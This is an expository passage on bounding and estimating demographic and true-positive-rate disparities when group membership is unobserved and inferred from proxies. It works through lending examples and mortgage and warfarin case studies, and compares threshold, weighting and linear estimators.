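The first full distribution gives both groups the same approval rate at each proxy value, which is always compatible with the totals. In the example, the lender approves 12 members of a and 48 of b in neighbourhood 1, and 68 and 17 in neighbourhood 2, for a disparity of 15 points. The second distribution moves a small probability ε from approved members of b to approved members of a, and adjusts the refusals to keep the totals unchanged. It does this at proxy values where both group and decision are uncertain, which guarantees room for the move. Since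 the disparity always rises with the share of approved members of a, it is larger in the second distribution. Moving a single approval from b to a in neighbourhood 1 raises it from 15 points to 17.

Demographic disparity has one possible value if and only if, at almost every proxy value, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision. ("Almost every" allows exceptions that together have probability zero.) Under this condition, the upper and lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds coincide.

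The example could meet this condition in two ways. If everyone in neighbourhood 1 belonged to b and everyone in neighbourhood 2 to a, the disparity would be the 25-point difference between the neighbourhoods' approval rates. Alternatively, the groups could stay mixed while the lender approved everybody in neighbourhood 2 and nobody in neighbourhood 1. It would then have approved 80 members of a and 20 of b, and the disparity would be 60 points. A proxy that predicts race poorly can therefore still identify the disparity if it determines the decision.

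Surnames and addresses do neither. In the *Management Science* version of their paper, Kallus and colleagues conclude that any single estimate based on such proxies is "fundamentally spurious". This is right about estimates meant to follow from the data alone, but too harsh on those that rest on a well-supported identifying assumption.

### How much a stronger proxy helps

Suppose the neighbourhoods were more segregated, with 95 members of b in the first and 5 in the second, and the lender still approved 60 people in the first and 85 in the second. The lender must have approved between 55 and 60 members of b in neighbourhood 1 and between 0 and 5 in neighbourhood 2. The total for b is between 55 and 65, so the disparity lies between +15 and +35 points. Because this range excludes zero, the auditor can conclude that the lender approves members of a at a higher rate, without assuming anything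 about how it treats the two groups within a neighbourhood.

| Members of b in neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Approved members of b | Range of the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 45 to 100 | −55 to +55 |
| 80 and 20 | 45 to 80 | −15 to +55 |
| 95 and 5 | 55 to 65 | +15 to +35 |
| 100 and 0 | 60 | +25 |

In the third row, an auditor who guessed everyone's group from their neighbourhood would be right 95% of the time, but the range would still be 20 points wide. Each percentage point of error in such guesses can widen the range by up to four points if the two groups are equal in size, and by up to about 11 points if one group makes up 10% of the population.

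The rows of the table describe different populations, but when an auditor gets better information about the same people, the new range always lies inside the old one. *Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a large class of problems in which two datasets share some variables but can't be matched.

In the original example, suppose surnames divide neighbourhood 1 into two sets of applicants. The first has 60 people, all members of b, and the lender approved 30 of them. The second has 40 people, half of them in b, and the lender approved 30 of the 40. The lender must have approved exactly 30 members of b in the first set and between 10 and 20 in the second. The neighbourhood therefore has 40 to 50 approved members of b, instead of 40 to 60, and the disparity is now between +5 and +55, which rules out a disparity in favour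 of b.

However, extra information doesn't always narrow the range. If the surnames had divided neighbourhood 1 into two halves, each with 40 members of b and 30 approvals, the range would have stayed the same. Even when the surnames did narrow it, only the lower end moved. A new proxy helps to the extent that it separates the groups or the approved from the refused, and an auditor can calculate the gain from the two datasets before relying on the proxy.

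All these ranges assume that the group shares at each proxy value are correct. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) notes that the tight bounds require the best possible predictor of group membership, one that gives the true probability of each group for every proxy value. If 70 of the applicants in neighbourhood 1 belonged to b, rather than the assumed 80, the correct range would be −30 to +61, but an auditor using the wrong share would report −15 to +55. The paper also describes a result by Zhu and colleagues that, when the predictor is imperfect, the error in a measured disparity is proportional to the predictor's error and to the true disparity.

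The totals in the two datasets may contradict each other, for example because the census is out of date. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which also deals with separate datasets, gives a simple method for finding every full distribution that fits both, and argues that useful estimates are still possible when the totals are inconsistent.

A lender that equalises approval rates between predicted groups may still approve the actual groups at different rates. If it approved 70 people in each neighbourhood, a regulator who classified everyone in neighbourhood 1 as b and everyone in neighbourhood 2 as a would find no disparity. But the lender could have approved anywhere from 50 to 90 members of b, so the true disparity could be as much as 40 points in either direction. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses counterexamples to prove that a score can be independent of a person's most likely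 group and still depend on their actual one. The paper calls this result folklore because its authors couldn't find a precise reference for it.

### True positive rates

True positive rate disparity is harder to bound than demographic disparity. The approval rate of group b is the number of its approved members divided by the number of its members, and the auditor knows the second number. The true positive rate of group b is

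$$\frac{P(A=b,\hat Y=1,Y=1)}{P(A=b,\hat Y=1,Y=1)+P(A=b,\hat Y=0,Y=1)}$$

Its denominator is the share of all applicants who are creditworthy members of b. Neither the census nor the lender's file contains this share, because the census doesn't record who would repay a loan and the lender's file doesn't record who belongs to b.

Suppose the lender's file for the original example also contained true outcomes:

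| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 50 | 75 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 5 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 10 |
| Would default, refused | 20 | 10 |

A group's true positive rate rises with its share of the creditworthy applicants who got loans and falls with its share of those who didn't. So the disparity is largest when group a has as many as possible of the first kind and as few as possible of the second.

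Group a has only 20 members in neighbourhood 1, so at most 20 of the 50 people in the first row there can belong to it. In neighbourhood 2, all 75 can. If group a included that many people from the first row and nobody from the second, its true positive rate would be 100%. Group b would have the remaining 30 creditworthy applicants who got loans and all 25 who didn't, so its rate would be 30 in 55, or about 55%. The disparity would be about +45 percentage points.

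At the other extreme, group a includes all 25 creditworthy applicants who didn't get loans and only 55 of those who did, all in neighbourhood 2. So 55 of its 80 creditworthy members got loans, or about 69%, compared with 100% in group b. The possible disparities therefore range from about −31 to +45 percentage points. Group b has 100 members at both extremes, but the number who are creditworthy is 55 at one and 70 at the other.

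Kallus and colleagues show that the range is sharp by checking that a group can have its maximum in one row and its minimum in the other at the same time. This is possible because the two rows of would-be defaulters can hold the group's remaining members. The range again has a closed formula, with the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds in both the numerator and the denominator. Swapping Y and Ŷ gives the formula for the disparity in positive predictive value.

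As before, the data give a single value for the disparity if the proxy determines either the group or the outcomes, where "outcomes" now means both the decision and whether the person would repay. Kallus and colleagues present this condition as necessary as well as sufficient. But for true positive rates, their proof that it is necessary covers only proxies with some values at which the group is uncertain and all four combinations of decision and true outcome occur. Other cases can be exceptions. For example, if a lender never refused a creditworthy applicant, both groups would have a true positive rate of 100%, and the disparity would be zero however little the proxy revealed.

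### Three or more groups

With three groups, there are several disparities to measure, and the value of each limits the possible values of the others. Suppose group a in the original example was really two groups of 50, a and c, each with 10 members in neighbourhood 1 and 40 in neighbourhood 2. Taken separately, the disparity between a and b could be anything from −30 to +55 points, and the disparity between a and c could be anything from −50 to +50 points.

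But a can't be 55 points ahead of b and 50 points ahead of c at the same time. For a to be 55 points ahead of b, the lender must have approved all 50 members of a and only 45 members of b. It approved 145 people, so the other 50 approvals must have gone to c, which has 50 members. Groups a and c would then both have an approval rate of 100%, with no disparity between them.

The partial identification set is therefore a region in the plane, with one disparity on each axis. (The disparity between b and c is the difference between these two, so it adds no information.) Reporting a separate range for each of the two disparities replaces this region with a rectangle around it, which includes some impossible combinations.

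Kallus and colleagues trace the region by finding how far it extends in each direction. A direction is a pair of weights on the two disparities. With weights of 1 and 0, the extent is the largest possible disparity between a and b, and with weights of 1 and 1, it is the largest possible sum of the two disparities. In the example the largest possible sum is 80 points, so the whole region lies on one side of the line where the disparities add up to 80. Such lines, drawn for enough different directions, enclose the region. The function that gives the region's extent in each direction is called its support function.

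Finding how far the set of possible disparities extends in one direction requires solving a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are each group's shares of the approved and of the refused at every proxy value. These shares must lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1 across groups, and average out to the group's known share of the people with that proxy value. Standard software solves such problems reliably, but each direction needs its own linear program, and a real dataset has many proxy values. Since nobody can try every direction, Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting the area inside all the lines drawn so far. This area may be slightly too large, but it includes every possible combination as long as the estimated probabilities are correct.

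Fan and colleagues found a much faster way to compute the same region using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort. Here, the task is to match decisions to groups at each proxy value. Once the auditor has chosen a direction, each group has a fixed value per approval. The best match gives approvals to the group with the highest value until every member has one, then to the next group, and so on. This requires sorting the groups but no search.

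It follows that the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and that each corner corresponds to an order in which the groups receive approvals. In the three-group example, the corners are:

| Order of approval | Rate of a | Rate of b | Rate of c | a minus b | a minus c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 100% | 70% | 50% | +30 | +50 |
| a, c, b (or c, a, b) | 100% | 45% | 100% | +55 | 0 |
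| b, a, c | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 | +30 |
| b, c, a | 50% | 80% | 80% | −30 | −30 |
| c, b, a | 50% | 70% | 100% | −20 | −50 |

For the first row, the lender approves everyone in a, then as many members of b as the remaining approvals allow (50 in neighbourhood 1 and all 20 in neighbourhood 2), and then gives the 25 approvals left in neighbourhood 2 to members of c. Two of the six orders give the same rates, so the region has five corners, and joining them gives the whole region.

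On the mortgage data that Kallus and colleagues used, this method took less than 70 milliseconds for each choice of proxy, compared with about 20 minutes for the linear programs with 100 directions. Both methods produced the same region. The number of orders grows quickly, from 6 with three groups to 720 with six, but the sorting rule also makes the extent in any single direction quick to calculate.

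Fan and colleagues also show that an auditor who cares about only one pair of groups can ignore these complications. The two-group formula for demographic disparity gives the sharp range for any pair, regardless of how many other groups there are. In the example, it gives −30 to +55 for a and b.

True positive rates are again more difficult because they are ratios with unknown denominators. The region of possible disparities may not be convex, so a combination halfway between two possible ones may be impossible. Kallus and colleagues fix the number of creditworthy people in each group, which makes the denominators known and the problem linear. They repeat the calculation for many possible numbers and keep the largest extent. The result is the smallest convex region that contains the true one, so it may include some impossible combinations.

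Fan and colleagues avoid this by first finding the possible numbers of creditworthy people the lender approved and refused in each group. These numbers do form a convex region, and converting each point in it into rates gives the exact set of possible disparities. They prove that this set is always in one piece, and that the range for any single pair has a closed formula. Their algorithm took a little over a minute on the data that Kallus and colleagues had studied about warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. A commercial solver took about twice as long. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original figures with the original method, but the computation was too difficult.

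## Estimating the range from real data: mortgages and warfarin

For each proxy value, the formulas for the range use the share of people who belong to each group and the share whom the lender approves. So far the auditor has known these shares exactly, but a real auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of records. Kallus and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on data about mortgage applicants and patients taking warfarin.

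With two large neighbourhoods, the auditor can estimate the shares by counting. But many combinations of surname and ZIP code have just one applicant, so the approval rate for each of them is either 0% or 100%. The auditor therefore fits two statistical models, which pool information across similar proxy values. One uses the lender's file to predict approval, and the other uses the auxiliary file to predict group membership. The auditor then puts these predictions into the formulas in place of the true shares. The result is called a plug-in estimate.

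### Where the plug-in estimate goes wrong

Any error in the models carries over into the range. In neighbourhood 1 of the earlier example, 80 of 100 people belonged to group b and the lender approved 60, so it must have approved at least 40 members of b. If a model predicts an approval rate of 64% instead of 60%, the plug-in estimate of this minimum is 44. More data would improve the model, but the errors of flexible models such as random forests usually shrink more slowly than the error of a simple average. The estimated range would approach the true one just as slowly, and its margin of error would be very hard to calculate.

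Where the maximum or minimum in a formula switches from one expression to the other, sampling errors in either direction can also shift an end of the range the same way. Suppose the lender had approved 80 people in neighbourhood 2 instead of 85. There would be 20 refusals and 20 members of b, and the disparity would lie between −20 and +60 points. Now suppose the auditor has only a sample from neighbourhood 2. If the sample puts the approval rate at 84%, there are 16 refusals for 20 members of b, so the lender must apparently have approved at least 4 of them, and the upper end of the range falls to +56. If the sample puts the rate at 76%, fewer approvals could have gone to group a, and the upper end is again +56.

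At the lower end, the same two errors give −16 and −24, which average to the correct −20. At the upper end, both errors lower the estimate, because taking the larger of zero and a number cuts off the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. The estimated range is therefore too narrow on average. A larger sample makes these errors smaller, but they still don't follow the bell curve that ordinary margins of error are based on.

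Kallus and colleagues point out that no estimator behaves well in large samples when many people have proxy values exactly at a switch, so they assume that few people are at or very near one. The original example only narrowly satisfies this assumption, because Neighbourhood 2, with 20 members of b and 15 refusals, is 5 points from the switch. About 7 in 100 random samples of 100 people would fall on the wrong side of the switch, but practically no samples of 100,000 would.

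### Debiasing and cross-fitting

The auditor can measure the average error of each model, because each file contains the facts that its own model predicts. Debiasing adds these errors back. Take the smallest possible share of people who are approved members of b. Let s equal 1 at proxy values where the predicted share of b and the predicted approval rate add up to at least 100%, and 0 elsewhere. The corrected estimate is

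$$\hat E\big[s\,(\hat p_b+\hat q-1)\big]\;+\;\hat E_{\text{aux}}\big[s\,(1\{A=b\}-\hat p_b)\big]\;+\;\hat E_{\text{lender}}\big[s\,(\hat Y-\hat q)\big]$$

where hats on p and q mark predictions, and 1{A=b} equals 1 for members of b and 0 for everyone else. The first term is the plug-in estimate, averaged over both files. The second is the average error of the group model in the auxiliary file, and the third is the average error of the approval model in the lender's file. In neighbourhood 1, the approval model predicted 64% when the lender approved 60%, so the third term subtracts 4 points and the minimum returns to 40 people.

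The predictions p̂ and q̂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they largely cancel, and the estimate comes mostly from the recorded data. The models mainly determine which expression applies at each proxy value. Errors in that selection are most likely where the two expressions are nearly equal, so they have little effect on the estimate.

Kallus and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the margin of error in large samples is the same as if the auditor had known the true shares. The models' errors still have to shrink as the data grow, but under typical conditions they only need to shrink slightly faster than one over the fourth root of the number of records. The error of a simple average shrinks faster, at one over the square root. With 10,000 records, the fourth-root rate corresponds to errors of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point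 for the square-root rate.

A flexible model can partly memorise the records it learned from, which makes its errors on those records smaller than its errors on new ones. Cross-fitting avoids this problem. The auditor splits both files into, say, five parts, trains the models on four parts, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once.

Cross-fitting also helps near a switch, because one set of people determines which expression applies and a different set supplies the numbers. Using the wrong expression then makes the range too wide on average, not too narrow. The correct expression for a minimum is the larger of the two, so the wrong one can only make the minimum too low. An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations should prefer this error.

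For true positive rates, the auditor corrects the numerator and the denominator in the same way. With three or more groups, Kallus and colleagues put the predictions directly into their linear programs. They prove that if the proxies take a finite number of values, the resulting region approaches the true one as the data grow. They leave confidence regions to later research.

### Confidence intervals around a range

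A confidence interval for a range extends each estimated end outwards to allow for chance:

$$\big[\,\hat L-1.96\,\mathrm{se}(\hat L),\;\; \hat U+1.96\,\mathrm{se}(\hat U)\,\big]$$

Here L̂ and Û are the estimated ends and "se" is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

Suppose the 200 applicants in the original example are a random sample, 100 from each neighbourhood, and the census gives the group shares exactly. Let q₁ and q₂ be the approval rates in the two neighbourhoods. The lower end of the range is q₂ − q₁ − 40 points, and the upper end is 200 − q₁ − q₂ points. Each end has a standard error of about 6 points. With a thousand times as many applicants and the same approval rates, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points.

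| Applicants in the sample | Estimated range | 95% interval for the whole range | 95% interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −15 to +55 | −27 to +67 | −25 to +65 |
| 200,000 | −15 to +55 | −15.4 to +55.4 | −15.3 to +55.3 |

The extra data remove almost all the uncertainty about where the range begins and ends, and leave its width of 70 points unchanged.

For small groups, sampling error can be the more serious problem. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that when auditors divide people by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age, standard fairness measures often show gaps that are only noise. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to group size. These tests account for sampling error, but they don't help when an auditor can't tell who belongs to which group.

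The last two columns of the table give intervals that are meant to contain different things. The interval for the whole range contains every compatible disparity in at least 95% of samples. The factor of 1.96 leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the total chance of error is at most 5%. In an appendix, Kallus and colleagues give a more complicated version that uses the correlation between the two errors to make the total chance exactly 5% in large samples.

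But the disparity has only one true value. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) proposed intervals that contain this value, rather than the whole range, in 95% of samples. If the true disparity is −15, at the lower end of the range, the interval can miss it only by starting too high, because the upper end is 70 points away. If it is near the middle, the interval will almost never miss it. The auditor can therefore accept a 5% chance of error at each end, which reduces the factor from 1.96 to 1.64.

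This reasoning fails when the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, because the interval can then miss the true value on either side. If the range were a single point, a factor of 1.64 would give only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski therefore modified their interval so that the factor rises towards 1.96 as the estimated range narrows.

In *More on confidence intervals for partially identified parameters*, Stoye (2009) found that Imbens and Manski's final result implicitly assumes that the estimate of the range's width becomes unusually precise as the true width approaches zero. Stoye showed that their interval is valid under weaker conditions than they had stated, though it still needs some of this extra precision, and proposed an alternative interval.

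The choice between these intervals hardly matters when the range is 70 points wide, but it matters more when strong proxies make the range narrow. An auditor who only wants to know whether the true disparity could be zero can use the shorter interval. The longer one is better for an auditor who publishes the range so that others can apply their own assumptions, because those assumptions could lead to any point in the range.

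### Mortgage applications

Because mortgage records include race, researchers can hide it, compute the range, and compare the range with the true disparity. Kallus and colleagues used public records of 2011 and 2012 applications from White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander people with annual incomes of up to $100,000. Their main dataset was a random sample of 14,903 applications, about one in a thousand, and their auxiliary dataset was the full set of nearly 15 million.

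They tried three sets of proxies: the applicant's county, the applicant's income, and both together. For county alone, they used the racial makeup and approval rate of each county's applicants. For income, they fitted logistic regressions, and for the combination, they fitted separate regressions within each county. The records contain no names, so they could not test BISG itself. The records also don't show who would have repaid, so demographic disparity was the only measure available.

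Kallus and colleagues first compared each racial group with the other two combined. Every estimated range contained the true disparity, but the ranges were wide and every 95% confidence interval included zero, so none of the comparisons showed which group had the higher approval rate. Little of this uncertainty came from sampling error. The paper plots the ranges as bars but doesn't list their endpoints.

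The ranges unsurprisingly contained the true values. The group shares came from the same population of applicants under study, so only chance or a poorly fitting model could have made a range exclude the true value. Kallus and colleagues also estimated the approval probabilities from the full dataset, which a real auditor could not do.

To see why the ranges were so wide, suppose that 10% of a county's applicants are Black and lenders refuse 20% of all applicants. The refused applicants could include every Black applicant or none of them, so the approval rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The rate for everyone else must be between 78% and 89%. The gap, measured as everyone else's rate minus Black applicants' rate, could therefore be anywhere from −22 to +89 points. A county's records can rule out a zero approval rate for Black applicants only if there are more Black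 applicants than refusals.

None of the proxies helped much to predict approval. County predicted race better than income did, but adding income to county gave little more information about race and barely narrowed the range. When Kallus and colleagues compared White applicants with each of the other groups, income alone gave the largest region of possible disparities. Under an added assumption that racial shares change smoothly with income, this region shrank enough to show that the approval rate for White applicants was higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same. The size of that gap remained very uncertain, as did the direction of the gap between White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

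Surnames predict race better than income does, so they might be expected to produce much narrower ranges. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, using voter files from six southern states that record race. They trained a model in each state to predict who would vote in 2016 and measured the disparity between Black and other voters in its predictions. They predicted race using BISG and its extension to first names, along with the small census area where each voter lived.

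The bounds of Kallus and colleagues again contained the true disparity in every state, but they consistently stretched from about −50 to +50 points. Each state's sample had 150,000 voters, so the bounds were not wide because of a shortage of data. These data are about voting rather than lending, and a lender with a different approval rate or mix of applicants could get a narrower range. Still, this is direct evidence that even good predictions of race from names and addresses can fail to determine the direction of a disparity.

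### Warfarin doses

The right dose of the blood thinner warfarin varies widely between patients, and a wrong dose can be dangerous. Several research groups have therefore built algorithms that recommend a dose for each patient. Earlier research found that these algorithms may work better for some ethnic groups than for others.

Kallus and colleagues studied 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose records included their best warfarin dose, which doctors had found by adjusting the dose over a few weeks. They called a dose high if it exceeded 35 milligrams a week. Their algorithm used linear regression to predict each patient's best dose from the other recorded data, and recommended a high dose when the prediction exceeded that threshold. The true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommends one.

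To imitate an audit with two separate files, they split the patients randomly into halves, then took race from one half and decisions and outcomes from the other. The proxies were variants of two genes (CYP2C9 and VKORC1), the patient's other medications, or both. The genes are unusually strong proxies because they help predict both the dose a patient needs and the patient's race. Their connection with race is so close that the consortium behind an earlier dosing algorithm had recommended using race to fill in missing genetic data.

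| Comparison of true positive rates | Genes alone | Genes and medications |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and all others | Lower for Asian patients | Lower for Asian patients |
| Black patients and all others | Direction unclear | Higher for Black patients |
| White and Asian patients | Higher for White patients | Higher for White patients, by a wide margin |
| White and Black patients | Direction unclear | Direction unclear |

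With genes as the proxy, the whole range for Asian patients lay on one side of zero. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was therefore less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. This conclusion requires the correct share of each race among patients with each genetic variant, which the random split provided, but no assumption about how race and dose are related among patients with the same genes. A hospital that took those shares from an outside database would have to show that they also held among its own patients.

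Adding medications narrowed the ranges considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black patients and all others then lay entirely above zero, although neither genes nor medications alone had been enough to determine its direction. This is consistent with the unclear result for White and Black patients, because "all others" includes Asian patients, whose true positive rate was lower.

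The result for Black patients needs more caution than the one for Asian patients. Kallus and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting patients in each category of the proxies, and combining genes with medications divides the patients, about 2,400 in each half, into many more categories. Small categories can make a proxy look stronger than it is. If half the people in a category are Black but the auxiliary file contains only two people from that category, there is a 50% chance that both are Black or neither is. The estimated share is then 100% or 0%, so the category appears to predict race perfectly.

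Cross-fitting guards against this, but Kallus and colleagues did not consider it necessary in either case study because their models were simple. Their theory supports that choice when every category contains many patients. The mortgage study came much closer to meeting this condition than the warfarin study, since it had millions of applications from which to estimate each county's shares.

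## Why common point estimates disagree on the same data

Analysts have three common ways to calculate a single disparity estimate from predicted probabilities of group membership. In the two-neighbourhood example, these methods give 25, 15 and about 42 percentage points. All three use the same totals, and their results all lie within the range of −15 to +55.

### Three calculations

An auditor who knows only where people live assigns each applicant a probability of belonging to group a. That probability is 20% in neighbourhood 1, where 60 of 100 applicants were approved, and 80% in neighbourhood 2, where 85 of 100 were approved.

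The threshold estimator assigns people to a group when their predicted probability passes a cut-off, t, and then compares approval rates as if the assignments were facts:

$$\hat\delta_T=\frac{\sum_i 1\{p_a(Z_i)>t\}\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i 1\{p_a(Z_i)>t\}}-\frac{\sum_i 1\{p_b(Z_i)>t\}\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i 1\{p_b(Z_i)>t\}}$$

People who don't pass the cut-off for either group drop out of the calculation. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in neighbourhood 2 counts as a member of a and everyone in neighbourhood 1 as a member of b, so the estimate is 85% minus 60%, or 25 points. This cut-off puts 20 members of each group in the wrong group. The estimate is correct only if the lender approved equally many of the misplaced members of each group, so that the two errors cancel, and there is rarely a reason to expect that.

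The weighting estimator counts each person towards each group in proportion to the predicted probability:

$$\hat\delta_W=\frac{\sum_i p_a(Z_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i p_a(Z_i)}-\frac{\sum_i p_b(Z_i)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i p_b(Z_i)}$$

An approval in neighbourhood 1 counts as 0.2 of an approval for group a and 0.8 of one for group b. Group a gets 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 85 = 80 approvals for its 100 members, and group b gets the other 65, so the estimate is 15 points. This is correct if the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, which is an awkward assumption when an auditor wants to know whether the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently.

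The linear estimator is the slope of a regression of decisions on predicted probabilities:

$$\hat\delta_L=\frac{\sum_i \big(p_a(Z_i)-\bar p_a\big)\,\hat Y_i}{\sum_i \big(p_a(Z_i)-\bar p_a\big)^2}$$

where p̄_a is the average probability of belonging to a. Between neighbourhoods 1 and 2, the share of group a rises by 60 points and the approval rate by 25. Dividing 25 by 0.6 gives about 41.7 points. In effect, the auditor draws a line through the two neighbourhoods and extends it to imaginary ones that contain only members of b (51.7% approved) or only members of a (93.3%). The estimate is correct if each group has the same approval rate everywhere, so that neighbourhoods differ only because their mix of groups differs.

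Each estimate is the true disparity for some way of filling in the missing cells:

| Approved members | a, nbhd 1 (of 20) | b, nbhd 1 (of 80) | a, nbhd 2 (of 80) | b, nbhd 2 (of 20) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (one of several possibilities) | 15 | 45 | 70 | 15 | 25 |
| Weighting | 12 | 48 | 68 | 17 | 15 |
| Linear | 18.7 | 41.3 | 74.7 | 10.3 | 41.7 |

If x is the number of approved members of group a in neighbourhood 1 and y is the number of approved members of group b in neighbourhood 2, the disparity is 25 + 2(x − y) points. Neither dataset contains x − y, so each of the three estimators assumes a different value for it.

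For a lender who decides by income, the weighting assumption fails if members of group a earn more than their neighbours in group b. The linear assumption fails if members of the same group earn more in one neighbourhood than in another. In most cities both are probably true. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) describes a simulation by Pace that separates the two problems. When the simulated lender added a fee based directly on race, the linear estimator measured the gap in fees correctly. When the fee depended on the median income of the applicant's census block group, the linear estimate was far off. The weighting assumption would hold in the second case if the proxies located people precisely enough.

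A larger sample would not make the estimates agree. Fisher et al. simulated samples of 100 to 50,000 applications in which the linear estimator's assumptions held. As the samples grew, the linear estimate approached the true value, while the threshold and weighting estimates converged to wrong values.

### The error of the weighting estimator

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out how far the weighting and threshold estimates are from the truth when the sample is very large and the predicted probabilities are correct. With two groups, the error of the weighting estimate is

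$$\hat\delta_W-\delta_{DD}\;\to\;-\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(1\{A=a\},\hat Y\mid Z)\big]}{P(A=a)\,P(A=b)}$$

The covariance measures how membership in group a and approval vary together among people who share a proxy value. It equals p_a(z) × p_b(z) times the gap between the two groups' approval rates at that value. In the example, p_a × p_b is 0.16 in both neighbourhoods and the denominator is 0.25, so the estimate is too low by 0.64 times the average approval gap between the two groups within a neighbourhood.

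If the true disparity is +55, the gap is 50 points in the first neighbourhood and 75 in the second, an average of 62.5. Multiplying that average by 0.64 gives 40, which is how many points too low the estimate of 15 is. If the true disparity is −15, the members of b do better than their neighbours, and the estimate is 30 points too high.

The direction of the error therefore depends only on which group does better among people with the same proxies. If group a does better, the weighting estimate understates its lead. An auditor may know from other evidence which group does better without knowing the size of the gap, and Chen and colleagues recommend the estimator mainly for that reason.

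The formulas also explain why the weighting and linear estimates differ so much. With two groups,

$$\hat\delta_W=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_a(Z))}{P(A=a)\,P(A=b)}\;\hat\delta_L$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and multiplying the linear estimate of 41.7 by 0.36 gives the weighting estimate of 15. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 only when the proxies reveal everyone's group. The weighting estimate is therefore closer to zero than the linear one, whatever the lender did. Someone who knows one estimate and the predicted probabilities can calculate the other without seeing any loan decisions. Under further assumptions, the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

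### The error of the threshold estimator

The threshold estimator has two sources of error. For each group u, let w be the share of people assigned to u who don't belong to it, and m the share of u's members whom the rule fails to assign to it. The formula that Chen and co-authors derive for the error in u's approval rate simplifies to

$$\hat\mu_T(u)-\mu(u)\;\to\;w\,\Delta_1(u)-m\,\Delta_2(u)$$

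Δ₁ is the approval rate of people the rule wrongly assigns to u, minus the approval rate of the members of u it assigns correctly. Δ₂ is the approval rate of the members of u it leaves out, minus that same rate. When the proxy is a person's address, Δ₁ mostly reflects differences between groups living in the same neighbourhood, and Δ₂ reflects differences among members of one group who live in different neighbourhoods.

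Chen and co-authors illustrate the second kind with a lender who approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, home to 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and refuses everyone in a poor one, home to 30 members of a and 70 of b. The lender approves 70% of a and 30% of b, so the disparity is 40 points. The threshold estimate is 100 points, because it counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as a and everyone in the poor one as b.

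In this case the neighbourhood determines the decision, so the two datasets identify the disparity, and the range contains only one value, 40 points. The weighting estimate matches it, but the threshold estimate is far off and the linear estimate is an impossible 250 points.

In a second example, the lender in the same two neighbourhoods favours group b among neighbours. It approves 80% of b and 70% of a in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of b and 20% of a in the poor one. Group a's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher because a larger share of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. The threshold estimate of this gap is 46 points, which is 36 too high. By the formula, 30 points of that error come from the difference between neighbourhoods and 6 from the difference between neighbours.

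If the lender favoured a instead, the second part would pull the estimate down, making it too low where neighbourhoods differ little. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which thresholding systematically understates disparities.

The estimate also depends on the cut-off. Suppose the lender serves two more neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. One has 40 members of a and 70 approvals, and the other has 60 members of a and 75 approvals. A cut-off of 50% includes all four neighbourhoods and gives a disparity of 15 points. A cut-off of 70% excludes the two new ones and gives 25 points. With a cut-off of exactly 80%, the estimate is still 25 points if applicants only have to reach the cut-off, but if they have to exceed it, nobody is assigned to a group and there is no estimate.

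### Mortgage applications again

Chen and co-authors tested their formulas on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. Their only proxy for race was the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract, a small area for which the census publishes figures.

The threshold estimator overstated how far Black and Hispanic applicants' approval rates fell below White applicants', and the weighting estimator understated it. The threshold estimator got the White approval rate about right, but its rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low. The people it classified as Black lived in mostly Black tracts, where Black applicants were less likely to get a loan than elsewhere. The weighting estimator understated the gap because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

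Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without an assigned group from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. According to Chen and co-authors, the error was smaller at 50% only because two larger errors, one upward and one downward, happened to offset each other. The errors could balance differently in another lender's data, so a low cut-off is not necessarily safer.

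For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, however, the threshold estimator overstated or understated the gap with White applicants, depending on the cut-off, and the weighting estimator understated it only slightly. These applicants tended to live in more mixed areas, and their incomes were closer to those of White applicants. So an auditor can't assume that the same method, applied to the same loans, will err in the same direction or by the same amount for different groups.

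### Other evidence on the direction of the errors

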